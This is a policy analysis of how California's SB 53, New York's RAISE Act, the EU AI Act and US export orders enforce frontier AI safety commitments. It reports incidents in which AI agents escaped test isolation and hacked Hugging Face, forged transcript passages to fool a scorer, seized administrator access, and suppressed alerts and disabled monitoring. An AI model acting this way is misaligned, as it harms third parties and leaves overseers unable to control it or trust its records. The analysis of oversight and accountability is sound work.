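A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The smallest company subject to the penalty takes in $1 million of revenue about every 18 hours.

In the earlier example, a developer would gain $100 million by skipping two months of safety tests, and rewriting the clause that required them would cost $10 million. Under SB 53, breaking the clause would cost an expected $50.5 million, with $50 million in lost reputation and $0.5 million from a 50% chance of a single maximum fine. The developer would still rewrite the clause because that costs less, as it would have done without the law.

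The fine's small size matters more when few people would notice or understand the breach. If the loss of reputation were only $5 million, breaking the clause would cost $5.5 million, less than the $10 million cost of openly revising it. The developer would then keep a strict-looking framework and ignore it. A larger fine would stop this. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, and if a court counted each of the 60 days separately, the maximum fine would be $60 million and the expected cost of the breach $35 million. The developer would then openly revise the clause instead.

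New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $3 million maximum makes repeated breaches more expensive, but developers there also write and revise their own safety protocols, so they can still avoid penalties by loosening a protocol instead of complying with it.

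SB 53 works better against companies that break their safety commitments through carelessness than against those that plan ways around them. A company that forgets to run a promised test can't undo the violation by amending its framework afterwards. The law also requires large developers to have a framework, which was previously voluntary.

Developers may respond by promising less in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Separating the two is a reasonable way to organise legal duties, and a company may want to promise more than the law requires. But it also lets the company put its more ambitious promises where a breach is less likely to bring a fine.

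### An ambiguous clause and GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over what OpenAI's safety framework meant arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. For models at that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging work or hiding what it can do.

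The Midas Project, the nonprofit that logs unannounced edits to companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, violating its own framework and therefore SB 53. Fortune reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

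The Midas Project read the clause as setting one condition, which OpenAI's own classification of the model had met. OpenAI, which had written the clause, read it as also requiring long-range autonomy, and assessed for itself whether the model met that condition. It had no definitive test, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but loses track of its work after an hour is less dangerous than one that can keep working for days. But a company that considers a safety clause ambiguous can clarify it before the release that depends on it. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who later criticised Anthropic's draft bill, saw no ambiguity in the documents.

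The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only that office can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project had no way under SB 53 to make a court choose between the readings.

If the matter had reached a court, SB 53 would have given the attorney general some help. Courts must construe the statute liberally to serve its purposes. It has an exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but none for failing to follow a framework. An honest misreading could therefore still be a violation, though probably a less severe one.

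The financial risk of choosing the convenient reading was still small. If the attorney general had a 50% chance of suing and a 30% chance of persuading the court, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $150,000 (0.5 × 0.3 × $1 million). In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A legislature could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write clear commitments.

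### An attack that California law did not require OpenAI to report

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Hundreds of its agents had left a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI published what it knew, though no California rule required it to. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

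The reason lies in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
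3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The fourth situation comes closest to applying. METR found forged passages in some transcripts, and the test was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. A regulator could argue that agents which forge records and attack another company show an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and that nothing close to a catastrophe followed. The developer judges this first, because it decides whether to file a report.

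SB 53's public reports on individual models would not have helped either. A developer must publish one only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to others for use, and the prototype mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release. The law does require frameworks to address internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but the developer again decides what to promise.

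### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. On 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court, Bonta sued OpenAI's for-profit corporation and the nonprofit foundation whose safety committee is supposed to oversee it.

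The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of developing and testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew were dangerous. According to Bonta, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections when it trains and tests experimental models, although it told the public that these sessions were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it broke its own internal policies.

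Bonta also describes the attack as one of many failures. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The other incidents in the complaint include access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

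The state first claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim covers the allegedly misleading statements about safety and the unauthorised access to other people's systems. Its other claim is public nuisance, which applies to conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

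OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions or goals. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Those disclosures may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it would still have to answer the claim that it misled the public about them.

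The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can brief investigators many times and still withhold the documents they would need to check what it told them.

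### What a court could order

The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from any misconduct, restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and pay civil penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

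The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single breach under SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. Those penalties, under the same law and a related one, were $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 violations.

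An injunction could matter more than the money, because OpenAI would have to obey a standard that it couldn't revise alone. Suppose the court ordered OpenAI to keep monitoring switched on whenever it tests a model's hacking skills. If the company later wanted to stop, it would have to persuade a judge to change the order, and it could be held in contempt of court if it ignored the order. In the cost model, the injunction would raise both C, the cost of revision, and S, the sanction.

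A precise court order would be easier to enforce. An inspector could verify that OpenAI was running required monitoring, but an order to use "adequate" safeguards would reopen the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, and a judge would have to decide who was right. Judges are not experts on AI testing, so they would rely on experts chosen by the two sides or appointed by the court. If the case settled, OpenAI would help write the terms.

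The suit could also uncover facts that voluntary investigations miss. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, might produce a fuller account of what happened. METR had to accept the period OpenAI chose for its inquiry, whereas a court can order a company to produce documents it would rather withhold. Myrow notes, however, that a settlement before trial could limit what the public learns.

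The courts are unlikely to act quickly. By 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. California local governments' public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. An injunction can come sooner, but even a one-year delay is long when developers release several generations of models in that time.

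### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Neither claim depends on SB 53, though it could still play a part because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" business practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. SB 53 also expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

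| Legal route | What the state would have to show | Where the standard comes from | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, breach of a framework | The developer did not follow its framework | The developer's framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law, misleading statements | The developer's statements were likely to mislead the public | The developer's statements, compared with the facts | Injunction, repayment and $2,500 per violation |
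| Public nuisance | The testing unreasonably endangers a considerable number of people | General law, as the court applies it | An order to end the danger |

SB 53's penalty clause allows fines but not an order to make testing safer. Its incident rules apparently didn't cover the attack, and a claim that OpenAI broke its framework would require the court to interpret a document OpenAI wrote. The older laws let the state ask for a change in conduct without first proving that the framework promised it.

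Of these routes, public nuisance depends least on what the developer has written. A company can leave itself fewer promises to break by weakening its framework or no longer reassuring the public about its tests, but it can't change the law of nuisance. The suit's reliance on older law therefore points to a weakness in SB 53, although the attorney general may also have preferred laws that courts have applied for decades. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from the complaint in which Bonta argues that OpenAI's technology may be new but the laws against harming and deceiving the public are not.

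The disadvantage of general law is that developers learn what it requires only after something has gone wrong. A court will decide whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonable when it already knows about the attack. Nuisance law gives little guidance to a company that wants to know today how securely it must isolate a model. A specific safety standard written by someone other than the developer would give more guidance, but SB 53 doesn't supply one.

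An order against OpenAI would also leave its competitors free to test as they like, so it would not reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it weakened its own policy. Four nonprofits are trying to reach the whole industry, and on 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists attempts by several companies' agents to enter or misuse outside systems, and asks for an injunction. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

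The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, Myrow reports. Florida's attorney general went furthest, asking a court to temporarily halt OpenAI's frontier development unless an outside party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's own framework makes outside oversight a condition of developing its most advanced models.

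### Proposals to extend SB 53 and efforts to displace it

In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed the law before it passed. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Constantin. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to prevent models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

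This would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition would apparently exclude the alleged takeover of OpenAI's own critical systems because no third party was involved. It might also exclude the case the company reported in October, in which agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those incidents matter to the public because a developer that can't monitor its models may not notice when they attack someone else.

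The proposal would also leave developers in charge of writing and revising their frameworks. An amendment would limit that control more if it required developers to give notice before changing a framework, or if it set minimum safeguards for tests of dangerous skills.

The federal government may stop California from enforcing the law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs either a favourable ruling or an act of Congress. Bonta says he has opposed three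 federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If the FRONTIER Act displaced its rules on disclosure and incident reports, California could probably still bring a nuisance or deception case after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But the state would find it harder to learn of the next attack, because it would lose the incident reports and regular summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires from developers.

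## The EU AI Office and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power under the AI Act to demand a developer's documents, test its models, order it to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it. Developers can lobby against the Act, a 2024 law, but can't amend it. The AI Office, which carries out this enforcement, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, since the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

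The strictest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. The European Commission can add others based on their capabilities or number of users. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

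### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission would normally use its powers in this order:

1. It requests information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, a developer must hand over the documentation that the Act requires and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance.
2. It evaluates the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page allows this when the information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
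3. It requests measures. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it can tell the developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It imposes a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act calls the first three steps requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses any of them. It prefers to start with informal talks, which it describes as "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a developer offers in a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer that later breaks such a commitment risks new proceedings.

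The European Commission has strong formal powers to evaluate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. METR negotiated something close to employee-level access at Anthropic and could lose it, whereas a developer that denies the Commission access risks a fine.

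The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint outside experts. When it appoints them, it must consider their ties to any developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert but can't choose or dismiss one, which avoids two of the problems that made the old Gujarat audits unreliable.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. If the AI Office lacks the staff to evaluate a model, the Commission can't use that power. The Commission can order a model withdrawn without an evaluation, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. It can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage.

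Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. This is about 11 days' revenue, and 1,500 times the most that California can collect for a single violation of SB 53. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with revenue below €500 million. Because the Commission uses the previous year's revenue, a company that had just doubled its revenue from $25 billion to $50 billion would face a fine of at most $750 million.

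The European fine is also harder to avoid by rewriting a safety framework. The developer in the earlier example gains $100 million by skipping safety tests and spends $10 million on rewriting the clause that requires them, which SB 53 allows. The Commission can still ask whether a developer that skips these tests is adequately assessing and reducing systemic risk. Let r be the chance that the Commission proves it isn't and imposes the maximum fine. Rewriting the clause then costs the developer

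$10 million + r × $1.5 billion.

If r is 5%, the cost is $85 million and the developer rewrites the clause, but at 10% the cost is $160 million and it runs the tests. The break-even point is 6%, or 18% if the developer expects a fine of only a third of the maximum. The fine is therefore large enough to deter this developer if it thinks the Commission is reasonably likely to prove a breach. That likelihood depends on how clear the standard is and how well the Commission can gather evidence.

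### Who controls each layer of the standard

The AI Act sets duties in general terms. A Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet them, and each developer that follows the Code's safety chapter writes its own framework.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can revise it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | The same legislators | The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the penalties |
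| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Not a developer acting alone, since the AI Office leads the process and the Commission assesses the result | The steps a signatory takes and the documents it owes |
| Developer's framework | The developer | The developer, though the Commission can challenge the result | The developer's own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk |

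Legislators have already revised the Act once, through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which was law by late July 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the package would delay duties for high-risk uses of AI but leave the powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* attributes the loosening to concerns about competitiveness. So companies' interests can influence the Act too, but changing it took about eight months and required the consent of elected politicians, whereas Anthropic removed its AI research threshold two weeks after finding it hard to show that a model fell below it.

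Independent experts wrote the Code in consultation with many interested parties, and it appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last for developers of models with systemic risk. Three weeks later, the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the relevant duties in the Act, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

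The Commission can give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. Even then, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, a developer could rely on the Code as evidence of compliance but wouldn't have to follow it.

The Code leaves much of the detail to developers. They must justify their criteria for accepting a risk, but they set those criteria themselves. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that they also have discretion over how much to justify and what counts as an adequate justification. The Commission isn't bound to accept a weak framework, because the legal duty is to reduce the risk, not just to follow the document. But to win a case, it would have to explain why the developer's criteria were wrong, and neither the Act nor the Code gives it a number to cite.

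### What happens to developers that refuse to sign

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

Signatories get less paperwork and more certainty about what the Commission expects. The Commission must also take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way. Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, they should expect to receive more requests for information and to give more detailed answers.

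Meta therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI and faces the same maximum fine. Refusing to sign isn't an offence. The main burden on Meta is staff time, along with the risk that the Commission will reject whatever method Meta uses instead. Refusal is a poor way to escape the Act, and it gives the Commission a reason to look closely at the companies that refuse. If the Commission treated signatories and non-signatories alike in practice, the main incentive to sign would disappear.

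### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

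The Commission sent one set of requests to more than 30 companies, asking about copyright and the content they had used to train their models. Mondaq reports that these companies had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in informal talks. It sent a separate set, about safety, to some developers of the most advanced models, but hasn't named them. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations.

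The last question gives evaluators' findings some legal weight. A developer that falsely tells the Commission it fixed a problem risks a fine for giving misleading information.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. It asked whether the incidents had harmed any EU-based organisations. By early December it was assessing the answers. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December or January. The Commission replied that it had so far sent only requests for information. It had announced no Article 92 evaluation, no order to change or withdraw a model, and no fine.

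It is too early to call this timidity. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of its main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". The six months end in early February.

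### Complaints and warnings from insiders

The AI Office has also opened channels for outsiders to report information it lacks. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a legal right to complain about that developer. They may notice faults that the developer hasn't disclosed, but they also depend on it for a product they need. Anyone can use a separate tool to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

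The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for frontier safety, because it lets people who work with a developer report violations securely. A report could reveal a test that a company ran and didn't mention. But an employee in San Francisco who used the tool would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated, and SB 53's protections apparently don't cover a report to Brussels.

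### Too few people to check the models

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Soares reported that 38 of the office's 145 staff were in the AI safety team. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, as putting the team at over 40. Most of them have technical backgrounds. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the AI Office as a whole, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

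METR's inquiry at OpenAI took three researchers six days on site for a single incident. A unit of 36 to 40 people could handle several inquiries of that size at once, but it also has to read every developer's documents, answer questions and prepare legal cases. It could not examine every new frontier model in depth. Touzet wants the unit to focus on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems right for catastrophic risk.

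The Commission can appoint outside experts from the 60-member scientific panel to evaluations without a public call. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the AI Office on testing.

But the Commission also needs people with recent experience of testing frontier models, and many of them work for organisations that have agreements with the developers. Under the independence rules, the Commission must consider such contracts, but they don't automatically disqualify anyone. Applying the rules strictly might exclude METR and Apollo, while applying them loosely would let in the personal and professional ties that worry critics of the voluntary system. The Commission could avoid this choice by hiring more of its own engineers, but the developers want the same people and can probably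 pay them more.

### American trade pressure

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price". Most developers the AI Office supervises are American, so almost any large AI fine could provoke a similar response.

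The Commission meets part of the definition of independent enforcement, because no developer can overrule it, dismiss its officials or cut its budget. But it also negotiates trade for the EU. If the US threatened tariffs on European cars, the officials deciding whether to fine OpenAI would work for the same institution as those trying to prevent the tariffs. A developer with no influence over the Commission might still get lenient treatment by asking the White House for help.

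So far the Commission has gone ahead despite Trump's warning. It sent its first AI requests for information a month later, then sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. These steps carried little political risk because a request for information doesn't allege a violation. Opening formal proceedings against two prominent American companies would be better evidence that trade pressure doesn't decide these cases. A separate agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would partly shield decisions about fines from trade disputes, though it would still depend on politicians for its budget and legal powers.

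### How much the Commission depends on developers for evidence

Before August, the Commission could only ask for access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered access to a model with strong hacking skills, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Anthropic agreed in June to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, test Mythos, but the two sides were still negotiating the conditions in July. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026) reports that in the meantime the US government had temporarily barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the model.

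ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the model's abilities. The agency received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers hastened Anthropic's decision to share the model. The wait for Mythos 5 shows why compulsory access is valuable, since a model can be in use for months while a regulator negotiates.

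The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and plans its own evaluation mechanism for 2027. Both should reduce its dependence on developers' results.

Martino Lena argues that access alone won't be enough, because many of the choices behind a safety claim look technical but are judgements about which mistakes to risk. One of her examples is the system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, which made its dangerous skills harder to measure. When the model refused a task in a test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

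Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, so the model scores 70%. A developer that counted them as failures would report 30%. If safeguards became compulsory at 50%, the way refusals were counted would decide whether the model needed them. OpenAI's method is more cautious, and the company disclosed it, but no rule requires a competitor to do the same.

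She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life when developers make such judgements, and require them to explain each one. The Office could then compare companies and spot the outliers. It wouldn't tell developers which choice to make, because she thinks fixed safety standards are unrealistic while the technology changes so fast.

Comparison would be an improvement, and it takes little effort. But the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can't use that power without deciding how much risk is too much. For some choices, such as how to count refusals, it could pick the cautious method and apply it to everyone. That wouldn't settle whether 50% is the right threshold, but it would stop developers from choosing a scoring method to get under it.

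### Models that never reach the European market

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American or Chinese developer with no office in Europe is still covered unless it doesn't sell the model there.

Few large developers would want to give up the European market. If a company with $50 billion in revenue earned 20% of it in the EU, being shut out for a year would cost up to $10 billion, far more than the maximum fine. So the power to withdraw a model may deter such a company more than the power to fine it. But a withdrawal would apply only in Europe, so the company could keep selling the model in the United States. Europeans would lose the use of it, and a catastrophe that started elsewhere could still reach them.

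Models under development are harder to regulate. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers believe that the Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

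On that reading, the Commission can investigate an escape after it happens but can't inspect the test beforehand. The companies may challenge even its power to investigate. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and developers must already tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But the Act has exceptions for research, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Newsit reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject that argument, a developer could largely avoid the Commission's oversight of its most dangerous model by keeping it in-house.

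Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, has proposed closing this gap with a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts that could take part in development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a dangerous model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

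Hungary's team would have the power that evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack. But most frontier laboratories are in the United States or China, where an EU official has no right to enter a building or stop a training run. The EU could deny market access to companies that refuse to let the team in. That would work only with companies that value the European market more than developing models without interference, and only if their own governments allowed it.

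### The international initiatives of November 2026

A global agreement could cover laboratories that the EU can't. Several EU ministers called for one on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises aren't enough and that governments have to take over. Three international initiatives had appeared in the previous month, but none can enforce a standard.

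In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory that skipped a test could say testing wasn't appropriate, and no body has the authority to overrule it.

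On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He wants independent oversight to back it up, which could eventually include inspections, but only if governments agree to them. Guterres can't compel any country to take part.

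A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The G20 has no inspectors or courts, so each member would have to enforce the compact through its own laws. The United States or China would therefore be responsible for enforcing it against most frontier developers.

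## The US order that shut down Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from its two newest models. Within hours, the company switched both off for everyone. Officials showed that they could stop a commercial model overnight against its developer's wishes, which no board, evaluator or European regulator had publicly done. But they had no published standard for deciding which models to stop, and their legal authority came from an export law.

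### A voluntary scheme for testing models

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models. Officials would get access for up to 30 days before a developer released a model to other trusted partners, and would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified.

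Trump's order states that nothing in this scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but a later clause preserves every power departments already had under other laws, including export controls. A company could easily have read the earlier clause as a promise that it needed no permission to release a model. Another clause denies companies any right to enforce the order against the government.

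### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

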